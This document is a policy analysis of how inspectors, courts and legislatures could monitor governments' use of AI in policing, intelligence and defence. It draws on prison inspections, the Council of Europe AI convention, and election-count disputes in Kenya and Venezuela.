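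### Inspectors at a site where a government runs AI

Standing consent could carry over to AI fairly directly. A treaty or national law could give inspectors access to any place from which a public authority operates AI for policing, intelligence or military purposes, including a contractor's offices. As with places of detention, the text should define these places by what happens there, so that a ministry could not escape inspection by renaming a building.

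Inspecting an AI system this way is difficult because the system, unlike a prisoner, is usually spread across several places. Police analysts might use it in one city while the model runs in a company's data centre in another, and the engineers who can change its instructions may work elsewhere. Inspectors would need the right to inspect all of these places during the same visit.

Unannounced visits work well in prisons partly because the evidence disappears slowly. Bruises last for days, and nobody can dismantle a cell block between the notification and the inspectors' arrival. But an administrator can replace an AI model or delete a file in minutes, so even an hour's warning could be too much unless the law also required records that the operators could not alter.

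An unannounced visit would still be a good way to find out how people work with the software. Suppose a ministry's rules require an officer to check every name an AI system proposes for arrest. An inspector who arrives on an ordinary afternoon can see whether the officer spends ten minutes on each name or five seconds, and can ask when anyone last rejected one.

Private interviews might be even more useful, but the witnesses would be different. A detainee knows what the guards did and often has good reason to describe it. The operators and engineers of a government's AI are bound by secrecy laws and may have taken part in the abuse. The CPT can interview anyone it believes has relevant information, but the treaty's drafters were thinking mainly of relatives, lawyers, doctors and nurses, and private individuals can refuse to answer. AI inspectors would need an explicit right to question operators,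 engineers and contractors in private, and the law would have to release those witnesses from their secrecy obligations in these interviews.

Inspectors would learn much less by looking around a data centre than they do in a prison. In its general report, the CPT describes cells of six square metres in which four people slept, two of them on mattresses half tucked under a bunk bed. Anyone with a tape measure could check that each person had 1.5 square metres, against the committee's minimum of four. But a rack of servers that translates foreign newspapers looks the same as one that selects targets for air strikes. The same model might do both jobs on the same day, depending on its instructions.

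To find out what a model is used for, inspectors would have to read those instructions, see who can change them, and check which other systems the model can send commands to. They would also need to choose their own sample from the records of past use. They could rerun some of the recorded requests to test whether the installed model had produced the answers. Models often give different answers to the same request, so a mismatch would justify further questions but would not prove deception. Inspectors would learn more from these checks about what the system had done than about how it would respond to an illegal order it had not yet received.

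Without such records, inspectors would struggle to contradict an official denial. The CPT complains that some governments respond to its findings of ill-treatment by reciting the laws against it, as if those laws made the abuse impossible. A defence ministry could likewise answer evidence of misuse by citing its policy on responsible AI.

The exception for national defence would also be a bigger problem for AI inspections. Few places of detention contain important military secrets, so a government can seldom plausibly invoke the exception there, but it could do so at almost every military AI site. Moving the AI system elsewhere for inspection, as can be done with a detainee, would not help much. The system itself may be the secret, and a copy in another building may not be the version the army uses. Inspectors of military systems would probably need security clearances.

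The CPT keeps its reports confidential on the assumption that the government receiving them can fix the problem and may be willing to. That is reasonable if the problem is a police face-matching system that keeps picking out the wrong people. But if inspectors discover that a country's armed drones will obey the president even against the law, a confidential report to the president's own government would mainly warn the president that the inspectors knew. The full report would have to reach someone else at the same time, such as a parliamentary committee or a court. The inspectors would also need to be able to go public faster than the CPT can, because the CPT must first hear the government's views and hold a vote, and the president could exploit that delay.

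Monitoring software would also require much more frequent visits. The CPT went to Germany 12 times in its first 35 years, or about once every three years, which may be enough for a prison.

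## The Council of Europe's AI convention: the missing standard for security uses

When election observers criticise a count, they can name the promise the government broke. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires genuine elections by universal and equal suffrage and secret ballot. In the Copenhagen Document, OSCE states also committed to counting votes honestly and publishing the results. Some of these standards now have numerical limits. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends that the number of voters per seat should normally differ from the average by no more than 10%, so an observer can check part of "equal suffrage" by calculation.

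If inspectors gained access to an intelligence service and found an AI system scoring protesters, they would also need a rule to cite. The obvious source is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

### What the treaty asks of governments

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty covers AI systems built or used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments must also address the risks from other companies' AI systems, but they can choose how.

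Several of its articles would be useful to a monitor. Under article 5, governments must take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. Article 14 requires them to document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to give the documents to authorised bodies. Where appropriate, they must also give the people affected enough information to contest a decision. Article 16 requires governments to manage risks throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, to test the system before first use and after significant changes. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) suggests that independent auditors could get access to parts of a system for such tests.

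But the treaty's duties are loose. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures, so their existing laws may be enough. Each government must consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but it decides which uses those are. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them effectively. An inspector could easily report that a ministry had not retested a system, but would find it harder to show that the treaty required retesting.

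Oversight is mostly domestic, and there are no international inspectors. Under article 26, each government sets up or chooses its own oversight body, which must be independent and have the powers, expertise and money to do its job. Under article 24, governments report to a conference of their own representatives within two years of joining and periodically after that. Lawyers at Bird & Bird noted the lack of strict enforcement criteria, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. A government can leave on little more than three months' notice, whereas Russia had to wait a year to leave the torture convention.

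The treaty is not yet in force, so a monitor could not yet accuse any government of breaching it. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. Even if four suitable signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would take effect only on 1 April 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed, but China and Russia have not. Switzerland intends to ratify, but expected only to begin public consultation by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

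### The exclusions for security and defence

Even in force, the treaty would do little to constrain intelligence services and armies. Under article 3(2), a government "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", with the "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Under article 3(4), "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this ..."

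A government may therefore apply the treaty to its intelligence services, but the treaty does not cover national defence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the security exemption also covers contractors. It does not cover the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, or ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. But the treaty appoints nobody to decide whether a particular use protects national security, so in practice the government that wants the exemption makes the first decision.

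Other human rights treaties still apply to the security activities exempted by article 3(2), so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates the case in calling the article a blanket exemption. According to the explanatory report, security measures that interfere with rights must have a basis in law and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The exemption removes the duties specific to AI, such as documenting a system, testing it and putting it under an oversight body. Without those duties, a monitor might find no records to inspect.

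ECNL (2023) argued during the negotiations that the treaty could just not mention national security. Courts would then weigh it against other interests under existing human rights treaties, which already allow limited restrictions for security reasons. ECNL also noted that several negotiating states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so that convention could not fill the gap for them.

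The drafters took the AI convention's defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. But the organisation's torture convention covers military detention, so a narrower exclusion was probably possible.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a face-matching system that an intelligence service shares with the police is not entirely exempt from the Act. The Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion partly on the basis that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI, but the Council of Europe's treaty, which is public international law, also excludes national defence.

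The United Nations has not filled the gap. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to write an annual summary of research on the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. It could probably examine police surveillance, but someone else would have to assemble the evidence for a standard on military AI.

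### Writing the finding

Suppose that inspectors visited the intelligence service of an invented European country and reported the following:

> Since March, the service has used an AI system to combine phone locations, camera footage and social media posts, and to give each of 40,000 residents a threat score. No published law authorises the scoring. Attending a lawful demonstration raises a person's score. No court or other independent body approved the system, and residents cannot challenge their scores. Analysts spend about 20 seconds on each name before sending it to the police. The service has updated the model 11 times without testing it again. One deputy director can change the scoring criteria alone.

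An election observer would end a report by naming the commitments the government had broken, but the inspectors could do so only in part.

| Part of the finding | What the inspectors could cite |
|---|---|
| No published law | The European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with privacy only "in accordance with the law" |
| Protest raises the score | Freedom of expression and assembly. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the use of face recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester |
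| No independent approval | *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), in which the court required independent approval for the bulk interception of communications. AI scoring is a different activity, so this is an argument by analogy |
| No way to challenge a score | The right to an effective remedy, though the court accepts that services need not always tell people they are under surveillance |
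| 20 seconds per name | No agreed minimum |
| 11 updates without new tests | Article 16 of the AI convention, once in force, but the service could claim the security exemption |
| One person controls the criteria | No agreed rule on how many people must share control |

Existing law is strongest on conduct that would be wrong even if the service kept its files on paper. It is much weaker on hurried human review, unannounced updates and control by one person, which matter most for the concentration of power.

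The better-supported parts also involve more judgement than most election findings. To decide whether surveillance is proportionate, a court weighs the intrusion against the threat, and the government may refuse to show a monitor its evidence of the threat. By contrast, observers in Bosnia and Herzegovina who saw officials skip parts of the count did not have to weigh the omission against anything. Outside Europe, the inspectors would have to rely mainly on the UN covenant's ban on arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

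### Two attempts to write the rules

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), would bar the US Defense Department from using AI to choose nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch. The department also could not use AI to track citizens and other "United States persons" inside the country, map their contacts, give them threat scores or keep files on them, with exceptions for cyber defence, specific threats to the military, and people who consent. It could not develop or use weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, apart from a few types such as supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks.

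If the hypothetical intelligence service belonged to the Pentagon, its threat scores would normally break the rule by themselves, without anyone having to weigh them against a secret threat. However, the bill has drafting problems. Its ban on domestic analysis has an exception for activities that federal law expressly authorises, but it is unclear whether the exception applies to the whole list or only to selecting people for investigation. The bill also lists nuclear targeting among the uses that a senior official can approve, although another section bans it outright.

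Gillibrand argues that AI may support decisions but must not replace accountable human judgement about force, detention or the analysis of people at home. For the most consequential uses, the bill would require testing, legal review, records that investigators can audit and a named person or chain of command responsible for decisions. The department would normally have to notify the congressional armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of such systems. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours afterwards. The public would not receive these notices, and the bill does not cover the FBI or the police.

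The text that Gillibrand's office published has no bill number and leaves the committee's name blank. There is no known report of a hearing or vote. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a disclosure requirement, rather than a limit on use, for offensive cyber systems that can start operations without a human approving each one and could affect civilian infrastructure. A government that authorised such a system would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed proportionality. The committee could question those officials in private and would then publish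 a redacted summary.

The private questioning is included because a written assurance is easy to fake, whereas witnesses would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has directly tested this idea in classified oversight. Still, the deadline would be easy to check. An inspector who found an authorisation dated 1 May and no notice by 4 May would have a clear violation to report.

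But the committees may not be allowed to receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive it today. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. Australian law excludes past, current and planned operations from review. The exception is the US, where the two intelligence committees can receive notice, but only of covert action. The defence committees learn of cyber operations under military command in a quarterly briefing, even though US law requires notice within 48 hours of a military operation to kill or capture a particular person.

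The classification is the researchers' own reading of the statutes. When they had a language model repeat it three times, the model matched their coding exactly in only 53% of cases but, like them, it found only one body that could receive the notice. They suggest building on Canadian law, under which a minister can block a review only while an operation is running and must give reasons.

Governments will likely object that the notice endangers secrets, so it leaves out the underlying evidence. A government might also avoid the duty by never formally deciding that a system qualifies, so the duty should begin with the authorisation. A government could still call an offensive tool defensive, and the proposal does not cover domestic surveillance.

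### The case against fixed limits

AI changes faster than legislatures amend laws, so a limit written for today's systems may soon forbid harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. For example, analysts could satisfy a rule that they spend at least a minute on each name just by waiting, and the rule would be pointless once another AI system did the checking. The AI convention keeps its principles general so that governments can apply them flexibly as circumstances change.

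Military competition is a harder objection. If jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, the drone must choose a target itself or fail. An army whose law forbids drones from choosing targets could lose to one whose law allows it, and Gillibrand's bill would bind only the United States. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve a particular weapon, under a procedure that gives committees 20 days and limits Senate debate to 10 hours. Though fast for Congress, this may be too slow in a war. The approving resolution would also have to name the weapon and its mission, which might help the enemy.

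This is a good argument about weapons, but it does little to justify secretly scoring a country's own protesters. An intelligence service could reply that foreign agents hide among ordinary residents. Gillibrand's bill already partly addresses that concern with an exception for specific threats to the military.

Limits on who controls a system should also become outdated more slowly than limits on the technology. A rule requiring two officials' approval and a log entry for any change to the scoring criteria would make sense whatever model the service used. Limits don't have to be permanent, either. Under Gillibrand's bill, approval for an otherwise forbidden weapon would expire after three years, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report recommends regular reviews of any ban so that governments can lift it if the risk falls.

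A monitor could also develop some of the missing standards itself. The torture convention contains no minimum cell size, so the CPT set its own. AI inspectors could likewise start from human rights law and set standards for retesting or human review, publishing their figures and revising them as systems changed. To set reasonable figures, they would need regular access to the services that use these systems, which the AI convention does not give them.

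## Kenya 2017 and Venezuela 2024: observers and computerised vote counts

Election observers also lack access when officials add up votes on computers that outsiders cannot inspect. In Kenya in 2017 and Venezuela in 2024, the authorities announced a winner and then withheld electronic records that could have confirmed the result. These two elections are probably the closest observers have come to monitoring the kind of opaque computing that state AI involves.

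### Kenya: praise before the votes were added up

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017 at 40,883 polling stations. Officials at each station counted the paper ballots and wrote the totals on a form called 34A. They then had to type the figures into an electronic kit, scan the form, and send both to a constituency centre and the national centre. The law required this so that nobody could change the figures on the way, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's later judgment, *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017). Constituency officials added up the station forms, and the electoral commission added up the constituency totals.

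The Carter Center had more than 100 observers in Kenya, led by John Kerry, a former US secretary of state, and Aminata Touré, a former prime minister of Senegal. Two days after the vote, the mission reported that voting and counting had gone smoothly but that electronic transmission had been unreliable. Only 30% of its teams at the constituency centres saw officials receive scanned forms from every polling station, according to the Carter Center (2017). The mission did not assess the tallying, which was still under way.

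Kerry was less careful in person. Before flying home he praised the commission's "extraordinary job" and told the opposition to "get over it and move on", according to Nation's *Ruling brings into focus role of election observers*. Raila Odinga, the main opposition candidate, complained that the observers had ignored the transmission of results.

On 11 August the commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won by 8.2 million votes to 6.8 million. It had used the constituency totals and admitted that it had not yet received results from 11,883 polling stations.

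After the Supreme Court annulled the election three weeks later, critics accused the observers of rubber-stamping it. Kenyatta's lawyer had cited the observers' praise in court. Kerry and Touré (2017), in *One Cheer for Democracy in Kenya*, replied that their early report had covered only voting and counting. *Re-evaluating international observation of Kenya's 2017 elections* (2019) largely agrees, arguing that the missions had withheld a final verdict and that their caveats got lost in the news coverage. It suggests that critics should look instead at how and when observers communicate.

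This is a fair defence of the written statements, but not of Kerry's remarks, since few listeners would distinguish a mission leader's opinion from the mission's findings. Monitors of state AI could easily make the same mistake, because they would probably be able to watch officials using a system well before they could examine the system itself, and seeing orderly offices would give them a good impression.

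### The order to open the servers

Odinga went to court on 18 August, claiming among other things that someone had hacked the commission's system and altered the results. His lawyers asked to inspect the forms and the computers. The judges granted 19 of their 26 requests, according to The Elephant's *2017 the end of the Kenyan judiciary's independence* (2019).

The commission objected that access would endanger the security of its data. To address this, the court ordered on 28 August that the petitioners be given read-only access, which let them view and copy files but not change them. The court's registrar and two independent computing experts supervised the inspection, and each side could send its own agents.

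The commission only partly complied. It withheld its internal firewall settings and a list of the interfaces through which its technical partners exchanged data with the system. It also failed to produce properly certified results of its penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

The most important records were the logs, which would have shown who had entered the system and when. The commission supplied copies on a hard disk but refused to say where they had come from. It finally offered some live access on the afternoon of 29 August, but the petitioners could not view the logs. The court's experts pointed out that the commission could simply have opened them in front of the petitioners' agents.

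On 1 September the court annulled the presidential election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. Its reasoning relied partly on adverse inference, which means that when a party defies an order to produce evidence, a court may assume the evidence would have damaged that party's case. The judges also shifted the burden of proof, which normally falls on petitioners. Because the commission held the records, it had to show that it had transmitted the results lawfully.

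The judges inferred that outsiders had broken into the system, that officials had interfered with the data, or that the commission had bungled the transmission and would not admit it, but they did not establish which. The last possibility involves no fraud. According to the Carter Center's *Kenya 2017 General and Presidential Elections* (2018), the court found no evidence of fraud or hacking. But Kenya's constitution requires elections to be verifiable, and the law at the time let judges annul one without finding that the irregularities had changed the result.

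As with refused invitations, a refusal to open records is weaker evidence of dishonesty if honest bodies would refuse too. Suppose 90% of dishonest electoral commissions and 10% of honest ones would refuse to open their logs. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a commission is dishonest by nine. If 90% of dishonest intelligence services and 80% of honest ones would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

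An adverse-inference rule could still be useful against an intelligence service, because it would remove much of the benefit of hiding records. But it would penalise services protecting real secrets unless the court offered them a safe way to comply. Kenya's judges offered one by limiting access to read-only and using their own experts, which made the commission's refusal much harder to excuse.

The ruling improved the commission's conduct. Before the new election on 26 October, the commission promised parties and observers access to its servers, databases and logs. The European Union's observation mission thought that the judgment had led to better transmission of results and more transparency. At the next presidential election, in 2022, the commission put the polling-station forms online so that Kenyans could add up the results themselves. Lawyers attributed the commission's caution to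 the 2017 ruling, according to The Standard's *How 2017 Supreme Court annulment of presidential election is shaping IEBC's vote*.

The political aftermath was much worse. Kenyatta called the judges crooks and threatened to "fix" the court. Odinga boycotted the October election, and officials postponed voting in 25 constituencies because of security fears. Kenyatta won with 98% of the vote.

### Checking a national count from a sample

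Good evidence about who had won in August came from a parallel vote tabulation by the Elections Observation Group (ELOG), a Kenyan civic organisation, rather than from the servers. In this method, observers go to a random sample of polling stations, watch the count and report each station's totals, which the organisers use to estimate the national result. Unlike an exit poll, it uses counted votes rather than what voters say about how they voted.

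ELOG had reports from 1,692 polling stations. It estimated that Kenyatta had won 54.0% of the vote and Odinga 44.9%, against official figures of 54.3% and 44.7%, according to The Standard's *ELOG releases parallel presidential results*. The margin of error was 1.9 percentage points.

The arithmetic behind such a margin is short. Suppose that observers report from 1,500 randomly chosen stations of similar size, and that a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 20 points. The 95% margin of error is:

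1.96 × 20 / √1,500 = 39.2 / 38.7 ≈ 1 point

About 95 out of 100 samples drawn this way would give an estimate within one point of the true total. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so organisers would need four times as many stations to halve it. The number of stations in the country hardly affects the margin, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

ELOG's margin was almost twice as wide even though its sample was larger. The same formula then gives a spread of about 40 points, which is plausible in a country where many areas vote almost entirely for one candidate.

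A margin of error this large can confirm a clear win but not a narrow one. In Kenya's 2013 election, ELOG (2013) estimated Kenyatta's share at 49.7%, with a range from 47.0% to 52.4%. The official figure was 50.07%, and he needed more than half the votes to avoid a second round. ELOG's sample agreed with the official result but could not show whether he had passed 50%.

The method assumes that the organisers have a complete list of polling stations to draw from. Each station must also produce a public record that an observer can copy before officials send it to a higher level. Observers must reach their assigned stations, since missing the difficult ones would bias the sample. In 2017, ELOG heard from 98.9% of its observers.

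Even then, a parallel tabulation checks only the addition. If somebody stuffs a ballot box and officials count its contents correctly, the false votes will appear in both the sample and the official total.

### Venezuela: the tally sheets that the government did not control

Venezuela's voting machines gave outsiders an unusually good paper record. After each vote, the machine printed a slip, which the voter checked and put in a ballot box. When the polls closed, it printed a tally sheet, or *acta*, with the station's results, and poll workers and party agents signed it. The sheet carried a digital signature and a hash, a short code computed from the machine's electronic record that would change if anyone altered the record. Party agents were entitled to copies. At just over half the machines, officials then opened the ballot box and counted the slips in public.

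Specialists had also examined the software, in two reviews described in the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). In 2021, ten academics representing both government and opposition read the source code line by line in 24 six-hour sessions. In 2024, hashes of the approved code allowed them to check only the changes, which took about a day and a half.

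The Carter Center sent 17 experts and observers to Venezuela. Its agreement with the country's electoral council guaranteed that the Center could speak publicly about its findings, in keeping with the ban on nondisclosure agreements in the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*. But the council withdrew its invitation to the European Union and required Venezuelan observer groups to get its approval before publishing a report.

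Before the vote on 28 July 2024, the council's staff answered auditors' questions openly and often changed procedures at their request. This cooperation ended on election night. Shortly after midnight the council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won 51.2% of the vote and Edmundo González, the main opposition candidate, 44.2%. It gave no results for individual stations and blamed a cyberattack. It later cancelled three audits, including an audit of the transmission network that could have tested this explanation. Even if hackers had taken down its website, the council could still have given the parties the results on a flash drive.

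But opposition agents had collected their own copies of the tally sheets across the country, and by 1 August the opposition had posted sheets from 24,533 of the 30,026 polling stations. Those sheets showed González with 67.1% of the vote and Maduro with 30.4%.

The government called the sheets forgeries. The Carter Center examined some of the paper originals and found that they had the correct security paper, signatures and codes. The online photographs varied in quality, as one would expect if thousands of volunteers had taken them on their own phones. The Center also compared the opposition's typed figures with the photographs for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. This result makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of the entries contained typing errors.

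These sheets were not a random sample. Some stations had turned opposition agents away, and the stations whose sheets were missing could have favoured Maduro. So the Carter Center calculated what the result would have been if every registered voter at those stations had voted for him.

| | Maduro | González |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the published sheets | 3,241,461 | 7,156,462 |
| All registered voters at the missing stations | 3,576,544 | 0 |
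| Total in this extreme case | 6,818,005 | 7,156,462 |

González would still have won. This holds whichever sheets were missing, provided the published ones were real and the council's own list of registered voters was correct. The council's final announcement also gave González 5.3 million votes nationwide, 1.8 million fewer than he had on the published sheets alone.

The Carter Center withdrew its team on 30 July and said that the election could not be considered democratic. In its final report, it accepted the tally sheets as proof of a clear win for González. The ruling party's agents were also entitled to copies, but the party never produced any that supported its claim. A Carter Center expert told the Organization of American States that the ruling party and others "know the truth", CBS News reported.

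The United Nations had sent four experts with a narrower job, which was to report privately to the secretary-general without publicly judging the outcome. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) stated that announcing a result without publishing its details or giving candidates the tabulated results had "no precedent in contemporary democratic elections". The experts examined a small sample of the published tally sheets and found all the expected security features, but did not check the vote totals. Their findings became public because the secretary-general, António Guterres, chose to release the report. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, welcomed his decision in its *Statement by the High Representative on the publication of the interim report* (2024).

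Nobody in Venezuela could do what Kenya's judges had done. Maduro asked the Supreme Court to verify the result. The court excluded opposition agents, published no evidence and confirmed his victory on 22 August. Videos showed masked court staff looking through what appeared to be tally sheets. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

Kenya's judges could treat the electoral commission's secrecy as evidence against it because they were independent of the commission. The Venezuelan opposition had no independent court to turn to, but it could still establish the likely result because the law entitled people with good reason to keep the tally sheets to copies of them.

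### Do observers reduce cheating?

Comparing observed polling stations with unobserved ones can mislead, because observers may choose places that are easy to reach or already under suspicion. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning observers at random, or by studying a case where the assignment was close to random.

*Field Experiment Estimate of Electoral Fraud in Russian Parliamentary Elections* (Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013) compares results at polling stations with and without observers in Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. A civic group sent observers to 156 randomly selected polling stations out of 3,164 in Moscow. The ruling party, United Russia, officially received about 47% of the city's vote, but its share was about 11 points lower at the observed stations. The researchers treated the gap as a minimum estimate of fraud, since some cheating could have gone on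 in front of the observers.

In *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007), Susan Hyde found a smaller effect in Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The OSCE did not assign its observers by lottery, but Hyde argued that it chose their routes without regard to how each place was likely to vote. In the first round, President Robert Kocharyan won about 54% at unobserved polling stations and 48% at observed ones. The gap in the second round was about two points. This evidence is somewhat weaker than Moscow's because it depends on the routes having had nothing to do with local politics.

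Cheating can also move to places without observers. Ichino and Schündeln tested this in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), using voter registration in Ghana in 2008, when parties had an incentive to register ineligible people. They randomly chose 13 of 39 constituencies to receive observers, then chose which areas within those 13 to observe. Registration grew less in the constituencies with observers. Within them, the increase was about a sixth smaller in observed areas than in unobserved ones, but some of the deterred registrations seemed to have moved to nearby areas.

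If cheats move to unobserved places, comparing observed and unobserved places overstates how much cheating the observers prevented. This was probably a minor problem in Moscow, where observers covered only 5% of the stations. Even if United Russia had moved all the lost votes to the other stations, its share there would have risen by only about 0.6 points. The problem would be greater in an intelligence service that knew which of its three AI systems inspectors would examine and could move sensitive work to the other two.

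The Moscow and Armenian studies also depended on official results for every station, because the researchers were comparing observed stations with unobserved ones.

### What could replace the polling station

Outsiders could not run a parallel tabulation of secret AI use, because they have no list of systems to sample from. Officials cannot easily leave a polling station off the list, because voters know where it is, but a ministry can start an AI system and delete it days later without anyone outside noticing. If outsiders do not know how many systems exist, or how often officials use them, they cannot tell what share of the total they have seen.

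Secret AI use also leaves rivals without copies of the record. In Venezuela, thousands of opposition agents left their polling stations with a signed record of the count. But when an AI system recommends that police watch somebody, the only record may be on a server that the police control, and the person affected receives nothing. International law offers little help with overseeing AI, even in elections. The Carter Center's *Summary of Election Obligations and Standards for Electoral Transparency* lists the oversight of AI models among the law's important gaps.

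Record-keeping laws could supply part of what is missing. They could require a government to register every AI system before using it, and to file the register with a body outside the agency concerned. The entry could stay secret, but it should identify the system, its purpose and the people who can change its instructions. If the agency also reported how many times it used the system each month, inspectors could check any logs of individual uses against that total and draw their own sample.

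Hashes could serve some of the same purpose as the scattered tally sheets. Each day, an agency could compute a hash of its AI records and send it to several bodies that do not answer to one another, such as a court, the national auditor and the opposition members of a parliamentary committee. If the agency added random characters to the records before hashing them, the recipients could not work out the contents from the hash. An inspector who later obtained that day's records could detect any alteration by hashing them again and comparing the result with the recipients' copies.

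This protection would be weaker than Venezuela's. González's supporters could reconstruct the result because they had the figures themselves. Someone who holds only a hash can prove that a record has changed, but cannot recover the original. If the agency destroyed its records, people holding the hashes would know only that it had failed to produce them. The law would therefore need a version of adverse inference, in which a court could, for example, presume that a missing record would have helped a person challenging an arrest or the refusal of a benefit.

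Hashes could also show that a service was still running the version of a model that inspectors had tested, much as Venezuela's auditors used them to avoid rereading all the code. The service would need to hash the model's instructions and the settings of connected software too. Matching hashes would show that nothing had changed since the test, but not that the tested version was safe.

A dishonest agency could leave a system off the register. Inspectors might catch this by sampling decisions instead of systems, because arrests and refused benefits leave records in courts and welfare offices. If they picked 1,500 of a year's arrests at random and investigated how each began, they could estimate the share that started with an AI system's suggestion to within about 2.5 percentage points. Finding even one unregistered system among those cases would show that the register was incomplete. Officers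 could still lie about where a suggestion came from, and the check would miss surveillance that never led to an arrest.

Sampling is also much better at catching common abuses than rare ones. If one use in 1,000 were illegal, a random sample of 1,500 would have a 78% chance of including at least one illegal use. If one use in 100,000 were illegal, the chance would be 1.5%. Stealing a national election by changing the count usually requires altering many votes, but an official might need to misuse a military AI system only once. For systems that can direct force, the law would need to require an independent check of every change to who can command them.

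## AI inside the US government: what outsiders can learn without access

Each year, US federal agencies must publish an AI use case inventory, which lists how they use AI or plan to use it. The inventories cover only some of the government's AI, but anyone can read them without an invitation or a security clearance, so they are the natural place for an outsider to start.

### What agencies have to list

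The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages federal agencies on the president's behalf, sets the rules for agencies' public lists of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post their latest lists by 28 January 2026. A typical entry gives the AI's purpose, outputs, supplier and the date it began operating. Agencies can report 20 routine uses collectively, including drafting documents and writing code.

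Agencies have to answer more questions about high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They state whether they tested the system before deploying it, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that an agency says it tested a face-matching app, but not how often the app was wrong.

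An agency can leave an AI use off the public list if the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, lets it keep the information secret, but not just to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. If it has waived safeguards for an unlisted use, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each. A monitor of secret AI could use the same approach, since these counts give legislators and journalists something to ask about without revealing what the system does.

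For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article gives the increase over 2024 as 105%, while FedScoop, a government technology news site, gives it as nearly 70%. The figures most likely differ because agencies kept adding to the 2024 list, which grew from 1,757 entries to more than 2,000. Both years' lists include planned, pilot and retired uses, so neither total is a count of working systems. About 9% of the 2025 entries had already been retired.

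The lists do include some law enforcement uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 AI uses in January, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Most of the 86 belonged to Customs and Border Protection and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One ICE tool, called Hurricane Score, rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE began using it in 2019 and has since retired it.

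### How far to trust the lists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 20 agencies' early AI inventories for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Fifteen contained incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

Some of these problems have lasted. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency's first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. The tax service had 126 active uses in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the tax service could keep 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. GAO also found that the internal list was incomplete, so the tax service's own managers did not have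 a complete account of its AI use.

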